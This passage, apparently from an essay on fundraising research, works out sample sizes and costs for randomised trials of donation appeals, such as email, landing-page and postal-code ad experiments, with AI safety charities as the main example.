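where p₁ and p₂ are the two response rates, 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for significance and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With 0.02 and 0.025, the answer is about 13,800 people per appeal. The same improvement of a quarter is much harder to detect when few people respond.

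| Response to the ordinary appeal | Response to the better appeal | People needed per appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5% | 2,500 |
| 2% | 2.5% | 13,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.125% | 282,000 |

A trial needs more people to compare the money raised than to compare the number of donors, because a few large gifts can distort an average. If gifts varied as much as they did in Karlan and List's mailing, a trial would need about 25,000 people for each version of the letter to detect a 25% increase in money raised.

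MIRI's fundraiser attracted about 350 donors, far too few for a useful field trial. Mailing lists are short even in the wider effective giving movement. The *Preregistration* of an email trial for One for the World, whose members pledge regular donations, plans for about 4,000 people, enough to detect a rise from 10% to 12.8% but not a much smaller one. Large charities have long enough lists, and *Donor’s Voice experiments* describes one email trial that sent about 182,600 messages. ControlAI may also have a long enough list if the people who sent its 195,000 messages agreed to further contact and did not each send dozens.

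A campaign could also test appeals by running a single advert and sending each person who clicks to one of two donation pages, chosen at random. Facebook's choice of audience would then affect both pages equally. If one visitor in 200 gave, the campaign would need about 56,000 visitors per page to detect a 25% relative increase in the share who give. At Samin's $0.10 a click, traffic to both pages would cost about $11,000. If only one visitor in 1,000 gave, the cost would rise to about $56,000, close to what Nadel sought for a survey experiment. Either cost is small for a field that expects to receive $1.85 billion this year.

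Comparing two pages cannot show whether asking people raises money, because everyone in the comparison has been asked. A test of that needs some people who see no appeal. In *Does Online Fundraising Increase Charitable Giving?*, researchers randomly assigned almost 8,000 German postal codes either to Facebook videos for Save the Children or to no videos, then compared donations by area. This method also counts donations from people who see an advert and give a week later without clicking on it. For AI safety charities, the hardest requirement at first may be getting enough donations in each area to detect a change. Showing adverts is cheap by comparison. Farmállatvédelem, a Hungarian animal charity, reports in *What we learned from testing 15 ads* that it reached about 178,000 people for €1,130.

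Each framing would need several versions, written by people who believe in it, so that one badly written text does not determine the result. The charity should survey a separate random sample about their concern, since Moche and colleagues found that asking about feelings before a request can raise the amount people offer. It should also count gifts for about a year, longer than the one month in Karlan and List's trial or the roughly five months in Karlan and Wood's. Lesner and Rasmussen's donors gave less to other campaigns after a letter, and an AI safety appeal raises no additional money if it only brings forward gifts that donors would have made the next winter.
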